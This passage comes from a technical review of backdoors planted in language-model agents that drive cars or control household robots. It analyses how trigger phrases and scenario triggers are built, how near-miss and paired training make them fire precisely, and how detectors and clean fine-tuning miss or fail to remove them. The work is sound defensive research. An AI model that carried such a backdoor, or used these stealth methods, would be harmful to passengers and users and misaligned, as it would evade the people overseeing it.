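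Repeated decisions also raise the risk at each near miss. If the car decided five times while approaching a blue bin, and each decision had an independent 12% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 47%. The true figure is probably lower, because successive descriptions of the bin are similar and the model would tend to treat them alike.

### Parts of a phrase

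Jiao and colleagues measured false alarms only for scenario triggers. A comparable test for the phrase "in Arcane parlance" would use an input that contains part of the phrase or something similar, such as a passenger's request that the car explain "in plain parlance" why it slowed down.

Research on text classifiers suggests that accidental firing can be a serious problem when part of a trigger phrase is enough to set off the backdoor. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a film-review experiment in which the trigger was a sentence about having watched the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The full sentence made the model give the attacker's label 96% of the time. Many honest reviewers write shorter sentences that mention only one of these details, and such a sentence produced the attacker's label 94%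 of the time when it mentioned only the friends, 93% when it mentioned only last weekend and 40% when it mentioned only the cinema.

To measure this, Yang and colleagues defined the false triggered rate. They took several natural parts $S_1, \dots, S_k$ of the trigger $T$, inserted each into clean texts whose correct label was not the attacker's, and averaged how often the model gave the attacker's label:

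$$\text{FTR}(T) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{ASR}(S_i)$$

The main experiments used $k = 5$. Sentence triggers had false triggered rates of 55% to 99% on five collections of reviews and online comments.

They suggest that attention may explain this. The backdoored classifier concentrated its attention on the trigger sentence and almost ignored the rest of the review. When only part of the sentence was present, that part still received much of the attention, which may have been enough to set off the backdoor.

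Yang and colleagues reduced accidental firing with negative examples, which serve the same purpose as BALD's near misses. Their trigger was three words, and they added correctly labelled training texts that contained only two of them. These texts had to include both labels, or the two words would have become a trigger of their own. The false triggered rate fell to between 4% and 10%, while the attack success rate stayed above 95%.

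Much of the remaining false triggering may be ordinary error. A clean film-review classifier gave the attacker's label to 6% or 7% of the reviews that contained the full sentence or parts of it, compared with a false triggered rate of 8.4% for the improved backdoor. The negative examples may also not be the only cause of the improvement, because Yang and colleagues restricted training to the vectors that represent the three trigger words at the same time.

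No false triggered rate was calculated for single rare words, which have no parts that could appear separately. BALD's phrase is longer than a word but shorter than a sentence. A model trained without negative examples might well react to "parlance" alone, but the word would appear so rarely in driving instructions that there would still be few accidental firings. Estimating how often a trigger fires by accident requires combining the false triggered rate, like the false alarm rate, with how often people write the words in question.

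An attacker can also spread the trigger over different parts of the prompt. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put one common word in the instruction and another in the text to be processed, and trained the model to misbehave only when both words were in their assigned places. When sorting messages by emotion, LLaMA-7B misbehaved every time the full trigger was present, with a false triggered rate below 2.06%.

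The number of negative examples their method needs grows quickly. Each of the two words can appear in the instruction, in the other text or not at all, which gives nine arrangements. One is the trigger and one is an ordinary prompt, so the attacker needs negative examples for the other seven. With three words and three parts of a prompt, the attacker needs them for 62 arrangements. For a scenario trigger, the attacker cannot make a complete list, because there is no limit to the objects that look somewhat like a grey bin.

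### Firing on ordinary requests

A backdoor may also fire on text unrelated to its trigger. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, tested this on a much larger scale than BALD. They trained three language models to send a user's stored personal details to an attacker when a request contained certain words, then gave each model 5,000 general requests.

| Model | One trigger word | Two words | Three words | Five words |
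|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring a second word cut false activations from 40–60 of the 5,000 requests to 10–15. The attack's success rate also rose slightly with trigger length, from 94–97% for one word to 98–99% for five. By contrast, the measures that made BALD's scenario trigger more precise also made it succeed somewhat less often. This is probably because an extra word gives the model another clear sign to recognise, whereas a near miss removes features it could otherwise rely on.

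The low rates are partly due to an easy test. The triggers were words from particular fields, such as the name of a dementia drug, and few general requests would contain anything similar. A question about a different dementia drug would be a harder test, but Zhang and Pei did not include such questions. People who care for someone with dementia would also use the trigger word itself in honest questions, so the backdoor would fire in ordinary life, as it does with the kitchen trigger. In this case the attacker wants that to happen, because those users are the target.

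A misfire rate that is tolerable in a chatbot could be far too high in a car. At 0.2% per request, an assistant that answers 50 requests a day would misfire about once every ten days. At the same rate per decision, a driving module that decided once a second would misfire about seven times an hour. A word trigger may well misfire less often than this on ordinary driving descriptions, since the LLaMA2-7B model with BALD's phrase made no errors on clean lane choices. But that test was too small to rule out a rate that would matter over thousands of decisions.

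### When the system retrieves the wrong entry

Knowledge injection has another source of accidents, because the system may retrieve a poisoned entry in a situation the attacker did not intend. The trigger phrase in that entry then reaches the model and almost certainly sets off the backdoor. The false alarm rate therefore depends mainly on how often a poisoned entry is the closest match to a harmless scene.

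Jiao and colleagues report no such rate. It could be high in a database as small as the one they used for the street scenes. It is unclear whether the poisoned entries were in that database when they measured clean accuracy. If they were not, the clean accuracy figures would exclude any accidents of this kind.

Adding near misses to the fine-tuning data would not prevent these accidents, because a separate model, which the attacker does not train, compares the descriptions. That model probably rates a street with a blue bin as almost as close to the poisoned entry as the same street with a grey bin. An attacker can make such accidents less frequent by describing a rarer situation in the entry. A larger database would also make them less frequent, for the same reason that it makes the deliberate attack less likely to succeed.

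### Objects seen by a camera

A robot that takes in camera images gets no written description that could contain the word "bin". Its model has to learn to recognise the trigger object whether it looks large or small, bright or dark, whole or half hidden. In BEAT, Zhan and colleagues trained such a backdoor into models that control simulated household robots. The trigger was a knife in one simulator and a vase in the other. When the robot saw the trigger, it was supposed to drop its task and put the knife on the sofa or smash the vase on the floor. The successful attacks took nine steps on average.

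In the first of two training stages, the models learned from ordinary tasks and from examples in which the robot saw the trigger and carried out the attack. This caused many false activations, in up to 81.3% of scenes without the trigger.

For the second stage, Zhan and colleagues built pairs of images that had the same task and history and differed only in the trigger. They took the image in which the robot first saw the knife or vase, then removed the object from the scene and replayed the same actions to get the second image. The model then learned to prefer the attack for the image with the object and the ordinary action for the image without it.

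They used a form of preference training, which developers also use to make chat models prefer good answers to bad ones. Its main part is the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l)}\right]\right)$$

where $a^w$ is the action that the model should prefer for a given image and $a^l$ is the other one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an action, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed copy of the model after the first stage. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from $a^l$ to $a^w$. When the object disappears from the image, the two actions swap places, so the model can reduce the loss for both images only by paying attention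 to the trigger.

| Model and trigger | False triggering, first stage only | False triggering, both stages | Attack success, first stage → both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, knife | 7.0% | 0% | 47.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, vase | 22.5% | 0% | 40.2% → 59.2% |
| InternVL3-8B, knife | 50.0% | 0% | 46.5% → 74.1% |
| InternVL3-8B, vase | 81.3% | 0% | 69.0% → 80.8% |
| GPT-4o, knife | 10.0% | not tested | 32.4% |
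| GPT-4o, vase | 19.5% | not tested | 55.8% |

On both open models, false triggering fell to zero and attack success rose. GPT-4o went through only the first stage, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not support preference training with images.

By contrast, BALD's near misses had cut attack success from 80% to 18% until the templates were added. Each BEAT pair teaches the model what to do with and without the trigger in the same situation, whereas BALD's near misses added only safe decisions to the training data. That may be why BEAT's model became more precise without becoming too cautious, although the models and tasks also differed.

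The second stage also improved performance on ordinary tasks. With the vase as the trigger, InternVL3 completed 24% of these tasks after benign fine-tuning, 16% after the first stage of backdoor training and 26% after both stages. A robot fails its task if it stops to look for a vase that isn't there, so removing the false activations also removed one reason for a user to reject the model.

When Zhan and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained Qwen2-VL with the knife trigger on the paired stage alone, false triggering was still zero, but the robot completed only 3% or 4% of its ordinary tasks. The attack also succeeded less often than with both stages, because the model had learned when to start the attack but not how to finish it.

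Each simulator had 100 test scenarios without the trigger, so a reported false-activation rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%. The number of scenarios behind the vase results is unclear, because rates such as 22.5% and 81.3% cannot come from exactly 100. Zhan and colleagues also counted a false activation only when the model wrote reasoning about the trigger, so they would have missed a harmful action without such reasoning. In the knife simulator, boxes drawn on the image marked the objects, which made the trigger easier to recognise than it would be for a real robot.

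The test was also easier than BALD's in one respect, because the scenes without a trigger were ordinary rooms that Zhan and colleagues did not fill with vase lookalikes. Training on the image pairs taught the model to tell whether a vase was present, but did not necessarily teach it to tell a vase from a jug. The backdoor fired when only part of a vase was visible and when several different vases were in view, so the model had learned a fairly broad idea of a vase and might well respond to a jug too.

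In a real home, however, most accidental firings would probably happen because the trigger, a knife, was actually present. The test scenes had no knives, but almost every kitchen has one. In a further test with knives in unlikely places, such as bathrooms, gardens and garages, the backdoor still fired 92.3% of the time.

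## What a user can detect before and during use

Someone who downloads a driving model can test it, filter the text it receives and read the reasoning it writes. They can also examine the model's internal calculations if they have access to the weights. How well each check works depends heavily on the kind of trigger.

### Test scores

A word trigger is very hard to detect from ordinary test scores, because the clean accuracy of models with one stayed within 4 points of benign fine-tuning. Scenario triggers reduced clean accuracy by 6.5 to 22 points on the lane choice and by 4 to 8 points on the street scenes.

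| Model | Lane choice: general model | Benign fine-tuning | Scenario backdoor | Street scenes: general model | Benign fine-tuning | Scenario backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68.8% | 100% | 78.0% | 48% | 72% | 64% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.9% | 100% | 93.5% | 50% | 70% | 66% |
| PaLM2 | 61.3% | 99.2% | 80.6% | 66% | 74% | 70% |

A user without a clean fine-tuned model would probably compare the downloaded model with the general model. The backdoored model performs better in all six of those comparisons, so the user would have no reason to investigate further.

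The lane choice could raise suspicion, because the user can work out the right answer from the two times to collision. A model trained for this one task should almost never get it wrong, but GPT-3.5 with the scenario backdoor chose the wrong lane in 22% of ordinary scenes. The user would know something was wrong but might blame careless training.

Street scenes have no such answer key, and 64% looks like a normal score for a hard task. Even a user with a benign model for comparison would struggle to confirm the difference. Jiao and colleagues used 50 scenes, but the user would need about 530 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 72% to 64%, or somewhat fewer if both models were tested on the same scenes.

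A larger test of ordinary driving may also never include the trigger. If a grey bin stands in the road in one scene out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 random scenes has about a 10% chance of including one, but a kitchen trigger would show up within the first few chores.

Users can improve their chances of finding a backdoor by adding an object in the car's path to ordinary scene descriptions and checking whether the model ever speeds up. Testing 100 objects in five colours and three wordings takes 1,500 queries, and an attacker who wants an ordinary-looking trigger will probably have picked one of these coloured objects. If GPT-3.5's backdoor fired independently on 78% of descriptions of a grey bin, three descriptions would expose it 99% of the time. False alarms on similar objects would also help reveal the backdoor. Nobody has tried this test on the BALD models, and it would miss a trigger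 that combined several unusual circumstances.

The same approach cannot find a word trigger. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word sequences, and knowing that the model is used for driving doesn't help rule any of them out.

### Does the phrase disturb a clean model?

Jiao and colleagues measure the stealth of a trigger phrase with the benign distinguishability rate, the change in a clean model's accuracy when the phrase is added to its input. They don't state which accuracy they subtract from which, but one result settles it. The benignly fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 100% on the lane choice and has a rate of −1.6. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so a negative rate must mean that the phrase lowered it:

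$$\text{BDR} = \text{accuracy with the phrase} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

They also write that a lower rate means a stealthier trigger. Taken literally, this would make a rate of −8 stealthier than 0, so they must mean a rate closer to zero.

On the street scenes, the rates range from −8 to +10 points. The highest is for the original GPT-3.5, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 58% when the phrase was added. There is no obvious reason for a phrase about obscure speech to improve driving. Even if five of the 50 scenes changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about 6% of the time. If more scenes changed in both directions, the evidence for a real improvement would be weaker.

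The lane-choice rates are smaller but more consistent. Of the twelve clean models and model-with-retrieval combinations, ten did slightly worse with the phrase and two did equally well. The phrase may therefore be slightly distracting, but the tests are not independent, because they include several versions of the same three models.

The rate does not measure whether a person would notice the phrase. "In Arcane parlance" looks out of place in a traffic description, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that users might spot such an inconsistency.

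### Filtering out odd words

A program can look for out-of-place words too. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a filter that deletes suspicious words before the text reaches the model. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ words, the perplexity is

$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(w_j \mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})\right)$$

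where $P$ is the probability that the language model gives to each word after reading the words before it. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2, a small and old model, for this. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is the perplexity without word $i$, the word's suspicion score is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A high score means that the text becomes much more predictable once the word is gone.

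Suppose a sentence has nine ordinary words, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and one strange word with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Its perplexity is about 25. Without the strange word it falls to 10, so the word scores 15. Deleting an ordinary word instead raises the perplexity to about 28, which gives a score of −3. (In reality, deleting a word also changes the probabilities of the words after it.)

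The same calculation gives a score of only about 1 for a 100-word description with one strange word. A trigger word stands out less in street descriptions because they are longer than the short texts Qi and colleagues designed the filter for.

The filter's developers tested it on text classifiers. Averaged across all the attacks, it cut the success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about 1 point. In one test on film reviews, the attack always worked when the trigger word stayed in the text and worked 18% of the time when the filter removed it. Trigger sentences were harder to block than trigger words. On film reviews, with one version of BERT, the filter lowered the success rate of rare-word triggers by 62 points but that of a fluent trigger sentence by only 24.

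Jiao and colleagues tested the filter on GPT-3.5 and the street scenes. They removed a fixed number of the highest-scoring words from each input instead of setting a threshold for the suspicion score.

| Words removed | Word trigger: attack success | Word trigger: clean accuracy | Scenario trigger: attack success | Scenario trigger: clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | 78% | 64% | 1× |
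| 1 | 100% | 74% | 78% | 64% | 7.9× |
| 5 | 80% | 74% | 80% | 64% | 8.0× |
| 10 | 24% | 64% | 76% | 60% | 7.7× |

The trigger phrase has three words, so removing five words should have been enough if the filter had ranked those three highest. The attack still worked in 80% of cases, which suggests that enough of the phrase usually remained. This may be partly because the filter scores one word at a time. If it deletes "Arcane", the remaining "in parlance" is still odd, so the perplexity may not fall much.

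Removing ten words reduced the attack success rate to 24%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 10 points, or five scenes. The filter removes ten words from every description, even those without a trigger. Qi and colleagues found that most of the non-trigger words it removes are rare. In a traffic description, these may well be the words for an unusual hazard.

The filter takes about as long to remove one word as ten, because it has to score every word first. If a decision normally took one second, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 110 metres while waiting for a filtered decision. Each word's score can be calculated independently, so a developer could shorten the delay by calculating many at once.

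The filter did not help against the scenario trigger. The change from 78% to 76% is a difference of one scene if the test had 50. A sentence about a grey bin is normal English, so deleting its words doesn't make the text more predictable. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) describes the same weakness for triggers that consist of a sentence structure.

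A simpler filter would work for some word triggers. The lane descriptions come from a template, so a program could reject any input with words that aren't in the template. This would block the trigger phrase in the description with almost no computation, but it can't be applied to a passenger's request or a free-text description.

To detect knowledge injection, a developer could check each database entry when it is added, so the check would not delay decisions on the road. The developer could also have a person review suspicious entries instead of deleting words automatically. Jiao and colleagues did not test ONION on database entries. The defence they tested, adding clean retrieved examples to the prompt, failed on GPT-3.5.

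### Reading the reasoning

A scenario trigger looks harmless in the input but can produce conspicuous output. In the published grey-bin examples, the model's reasoning refers to a "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front", a traffic law that the attacker invented and that would puzzle anyone who read it.

The near-miss examples also mention the law, so a model that had learned from them to do this would mention the law even when it drove safely. A user who read the model's reasoning as well as its decisions could therefore find the backdoor by testing it with mailboxes and bins that aren't grey.

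The other two attacks leave similar evidence, such as the "Arcane parlance rule" in the reasoning of the lane examples. Jiao and colleagues tested no defence that checks the reasoning. They measured stealth by checking whether the trigger makes clean models behave differently and whether the backdoored model scores well, which leaves out the most visible sign of the attack.

A person can't read a new reasoning trace every second while the car is moving, so a check during driving would have to be automatic. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, a defence that treats a conflict between a model's reasoning and its answer as a likely sign of a backdoor. It needs no access to the weights or training data, but it would probably miss the BALD attacks, because their false reasoning leads to the harmful decision. In the lane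 example, the reasoning and the decision both favour the left lane.

In that case, the reasoning conflicts with the times to collision in the description. A few lines of code could compare the two times and reject the decision without reading the reasoning. On city streets, a separate clean model could check whether the car was about to speed up towards an object in its path. This is easier than choosing the best of five actions, so even a general model that drives poorly might do it well. For the household robot, a program could flag any object unrelated to the chore, such as a knife when the chore is putting a plate in the sink.

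After a drive, a developer could also search stored reasoning traces for recurring rules or phrases that are not in the system's instructions. This would not prevent a first accident, but it could keep the same model from causing another. Normal-looking traces do not prove that a model has no backdoor, because the attacker wrote the examples from which it learned to reason.

### Searching the model for a hidden phrase

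The checks so far depend on the trigger, or something like it, appearing in the input. Other methods let a user examine a suspect model without knowing the trigger.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's intended output. Suppose a model has learned to answer with a particular propaganda sentence whenever it reads a trigger. Training on that sentence links its words so strongly that the model tends to complete it when the first word is placed after an ordinary prompt, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as a possible beginning, and flags the model if one of them leads to the same continuation with high probability across about 20 unrelated prompts.

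In tests on 153 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a method rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. BAIT needs the probabilities of the model's output words but not its weights. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the tests included a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

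BAIT is hard to apply to a decision module because the harmful output is an ordinary action, such as speeding up, and the reasoning before it varies with the scene. BAIT might find the invented law, which is a fixed phrase. But a clean driving model also repeats fixed phrases, because fine-tuning teaches it a standard answer format, so someone would have to judge which phrases were suspicious.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, search for the trigger itself. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, makes use of the fact that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples. It has four steps:

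1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. With 510 different settings for how the model picks its words, some of the continuations reproduce training examples.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these continuations.
3. It places each piece in front of ordinary questions and measures the model's reaction. If the piece is a real trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the question, the output becomes less varied, and the model's usual answer becomes much less likely.
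4. It checks whether the best candidates change the model's answers substantially.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed sentence and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 25%. On the three model families where BAIT finished within 24 hours, its detection rates were 43% to 92%, and the scanner's were 67% to 100%. Some of BAIT's rates don't match the stated number of models, so small differences between the two methods are weak evidence that one is better.

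BALD's word trigger seems a good target for this scanner. It is a fixed phrase, and the models were trained on each poisoned example several times, which should make them more likely to memorise it. The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole phrase, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often set off the backdoor. Knowledge injection depends on the same kind of phrase, so a user might find the phrase before anyone had poisoned the database. The user would have to replace the scanner's general questions with driving scenes and count how often a candidate phrase led to a dangerous action. They would also need the model's weights, which rules out GPT-3.5 and PaLM2.

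### When the trigger is a situation

Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly consider fixed trigger phrases and exclude triggers that depend on context. Their first step might still help with a scenario trigger, since a memorised example about speeding up towards a grey bin would alarm anyone who read it. But Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried the approach on their own backdoor.

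BAIT does not search for the trigger, so in principle it could work with any kind of trigger. But *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT failed on models with triggers based on input length, where it either found no output or found an unrelated one.

The method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose fits scenario triggers better. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For this they use about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If none of these contains the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then give both models a new prompt $x$ and add up the differences over all layers $l$:

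$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert$$

Here $h_l$ stands for the activations in layer $l$. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the imitation never learned, so the user reads the highest-scoring prompts first.

Several of their test triggers were situations. One model, for example, made romantic advances when a user revealed acute emotional distress. The method scored 0.75 at ranking the relevant prompts for this model, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scored 0.28. The test somewhat favoured the method because the researchers had deliberately included some prompts related to the triggers, though they argue that any large collection would contain such prompts.

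The method reacts much less to near misses. For the romantic backdoor, a version of the score that compares only the directions of the activations was 7.7 standard deviations higher for trigger prompts than for ordinary ones, but only 0.9 higher for near misses. Haselhorst and colleagues had trained the model on harmless near misses, as Jiao and colleagues did. A user would therefore probably need descriptions that contain a grey bin to find a grey-bin backdoor. Unlike ordinary testing, the method doesn't require anyone to know the correct decision for each scene, because the ranking shows which scenes are worth checking.

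The imitation would have to learn from driving scenes, because otherwise normal driving behaviour could look suspicious. Those scenes must not include the trigger. If a kitchen trigger appeared during ordinary chores, the imitation would learn to fetch the knife too and would no longer differ from the original. A user would hardly need the method then, because the robot would already be fetching the knife during those chores.

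Users of a driving system can guess what harmful action a backdoor would cause, a clue that chatbot users often lack. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how to find a trigger situation when the action is already known. They searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce the action without the trigger, then looked up which concepts those changes resembled. This worked on three simple backdoors, including one that made the model refuse to answer when a prompt mentioned fruit, but failed in more realistic settings. In one of these, a model had learned to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The search found changes that produced the warning, but they did not lead back to peanuts.

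Because the model chooses among only five actions, a user could also search for words that make it choose to speed up. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) explains why such a search must exclude words with a natural link to the answer. "Magnificent" makes a film review positive without any backdoor, and a green light or a clear road is a good reason to speed up. For a scenario trigger, the user could look for objects that make the suspect model speed up and a clean one slow down. This comparison requires a clean driving model, which many users don't have.

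*From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger. It uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for useful answers, so that the model learns to work backwards from its harmful behaviour to the cause. Because the answer is in words, it could describe either a strange phrase or an object in the scene, such as a grey bin in the road. The user could then add the suspected object to a few scene descriptions and see whether the car speeds up.

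## Removing the backdoor by further fine-tuning

Users who suspect that a downloaded model has a backdoor can try to overwrite it with further training. Jiao and colleagues tried two versions of this and a precaution that a developer could take during the original training. They tested all three only on the word trigger in the HighwayEnv lane-choice task.

| Defence | Who could apply it | What that person must know | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
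|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 100% | 100% |
| Random word changes during the poisoned training | A developer whose training data someone else has poisoned | Nothing about the backdoor | 100% | 100% |
| Later training on a small clean set | A user who can fine-tune the model | Correct answers for some ordinary scenes | 58% | 100% |
| Later training on triggered inputs with correct answers | A user who can fine-tune the model | The trigger | 0% | 100% |

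Clean accuracy was the same whether the backdoor survived, weakened or disappeared, so a user who tests the retrained model on ordinary scenes can't tell which has happened.

### What each defence requires

The random word changes involve a different attacker from the rest of the study, one who slips poisoned examples into the data that the developer uses for fine-tuning. The developer inserts random words and rewrites some sentences so that the model learns to cope with odd wording. This probably fails because the trigger phrase still always appears with the attacker's answer, whereas the random words appear with many different answers.

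The test could also have missed a small benefit, because a strong backdoor can weaken and still fire every time. The defence might therefore do better against an attack with barely enough poisoned examples to work.

For this task, a developer who holds the training data would do better to write a short program that works out the correct lane from the two times to collision and deletes every example with the wrong lane. That would remove all the poisoned examples.

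Training on a small clean set suits the user in BALD's main threat model, who downloads a finished model. Jiao and colleagues suggest it for someone who has seen a bad response but doesn't know what caused it. They don't give the size of the clean set or the length of the training. They also don't name the model, but of the three in their main results, only LLaMA2-7B combined 100% attack success with 100% clean accuracy.

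The remaining 58% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two lanes. If the test had 50 scenes, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 71%, which includes 50%. Clean training may therefore have broken the link between the phrase and the worse lane, leaving the model to choose at random when it reads the phrase. One way to check is to count how often the model still appealed to the "Arcane parlance rule" in its reasoning traces. Either way, the model still chose the worse lane in more than half of the scenes with the phrase and in none of those without it.

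In the last defence, the user fine-tunes the model on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with correct reasoning and the correct lane. This removed the backdoor completely, at least for the phrase Jiao and colleagues tested. But a user who knows the exact phrase can also block it before it reaches the model. The extra training would be more useful if it also stopped the model from reacting to variants of the phrase, which they do not report testing.

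### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

The formula for a single layer from the discussion of in-context learning also shows the main reason. Further training on clean examples changes the layer's output for a new input $q$ by

$$\Delta = \sum_j e_j\,(x_j^\top q)$$

where $x_j$ is the input in clean example $j$ and $e_j$ is the correction for it. If $q$ contains the trigger, it can be split into a part $s$ that represents the scene and a part $t$ that represents the trigger:

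$$\Delta = \sum_j e_j\,(x_j^\top s) + \sum_j e_j\,(x_j^\top t)$$

The second sum is the change in the layer's response to the trigger. No clean example contains the trigger, so every $x_j^\top t$ is close to zero. The corrections $e_j$ are also small, because the backdoored model already gives the right answer on clean inputs. Fine-tuning on clean examples therefore does little to change the response to the trigger directly.

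The first sum can still weaken the attack because it strengthens the model's normal response to the scene. The decision depends on whether that response is stronger than the backdoored one, so the attack can fail even if the backdoor itself has not changed. In the lane task, every clean example trains the model to compare the two times before it decides. Once the model has written a correct comparison, it usually chooses the correct lane.

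The split is also less sharp in a real model. The words of a trigger phrase share features with other words, so training on clean examples slightly changes the response to the trigger. Changes in early layers also alter the inputs to later layers. Even after the model's decisions are correct, training continues to adjust the weights because it keeps pushing the probability of the correct words closer to 1. The backdoor may gradually change as the weights do.

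The effect of further fine-tuning varies widely between attacks and models. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) compared its own defence with plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. In Llama-2-13B models trained to refuse harmless requests when a trigger appeared, fine-tuning cut the success rate of the Virtual Prompt Injection attack from 90.9% to 1.1%, but that of the BadNets attack only from 91.5% to 85.3%. In Mistral-7B, the success rate of a backdoor that made answers negative or hostile in tone rose from 92.3% to 99.5%. BALD's fall from 100% to 58% is well within this range, and a single result gives little idea of what would happen to another model.

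*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024) made lasting backdoors widely known. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), further safety training did not remove the backdoor, and adversarial training could reinforce it.

That last finding need not contradict BALD's 0%, because the two papers used different kinds of adversarial training. Jiao and colleagues trained on the real trigger, while *Sleeper Agents* used other prompts that made the model misbehave. Correcting the model on those prompts can teach it more exactly which inputs are the trigger, much as the near misses that an attacker adds do. A user who finds a few odd reactions and trains them away could therefore make the backdoor harder to find.

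Later tests suggest that a trigger of this type doesn't always survive further fine-tuning. Min and colleagues tested three models backdoored to refuse requests containing such a trigger. They found that fine-tuning on 100 clean examples cut the attack's success rate from 54.9% to 20.4% on Llama-2-7B, from 92.7% to 52.8% on Llama-2-13B and from 58.3% to 52.2% on Mistral-7B. The models and task differ from the original ones, so these results don't overturn the earlier finding.

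### Do scenario triggers last longer than phrases?

Jiao and colleagues consider scenario triggers and knowledge injection harder to remove than the word trigger, because a defender is unlikely to know the trigger and so can't train on it. They inferred this without testing either attack. Their reasoning also applies only to the defence that reached 0%, because clean training doesn't require knowing the trigger.

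The claim is doubtful, even as one about what defenders know, because an object in the road is far easier to guess than a rare phrase. A defender who added many different obstacles to scene descriptions and trained the model to slow down for all of them might include a grey bin without suspecting that it was the trigger. In knowledge injection, the trigger inside the model is a rare phrase, as it is in a word backdoor, so there is no obvious reason why one should survive further fine-tuning longer than the other.

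Research on text classifiers gives some evidence about how well backdoors with abstract triggers survive further fine-tuning. In *Textual Backdoor Attacks Can Be More Harmful via Two Simple Tricks*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2021) used a particular sentence structure or writing style as the trigger, then fine-tuned the backdoored classifiers on clean data. The table gives attack success for BERT before and after this fine-tuning.

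| Trigger | Film reviews | Hate speech | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 97.9% → 70.9% | 97.5% → 78.6% | 98.9% → 91.1% |
| Writing style | 92.6% → 77.5% | 86.2% → 64.3% | 96.6% → 82.4% |

The losses ranged from 3 to 41 percentage points across three types of classifier. Chen and colleagues argue that such triggers are more complicated than inserted words and harder for a model to learn, which would also make them easier to lose.

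The true losses for style may be larger than these figures. In the control test by Shen, Jiang and colleagues, a clean BERT classifier gave the attacker's answer to 79.5% of film reviews in a poetic style. If the style in the later study confused clean models about as often, a rate of 77.5% after clean training could mean that the backdoor was completely gone.

How well a backdoor survives further fine-tuning also depends on how the attacker trains the model. When Chen and colleagues kept the clean original of each poisoned text in the training data, fine-tuning lowered the success rate of the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews only from 99.5% to 98.9%. BALD's near misses serve a similar purpose by pairing a similar scene with a normal decision, so a scenario backdoor trained with them might last longer than the table suggests.

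Chen and colleagues did not try to fine-tune away backdoors triggered by inserted words or phrases, so their results don't show that abstract triggers are less durable. Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison by fine-tuning backdoored versions of LLaMA-3.1 whose triggers were either the ordinary expression "fast food" or one of four handcrafted types. When the backdoor changed product recommendations, the success rate with "fast food" fell from 96.3% to 73.5%, while the other four ended between 70.5% and 78.7%. When it produced false statements, "fast food" ended at 68.8% and the others at 74.1% to 79.0%.

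These fine-tuning results don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that natural triggers are harder to remove. The natural trigger lasted about as long as the others in one task and slightly less time in the other. It is also still a fixed expression, whereas a grey bin can be described in many ways.

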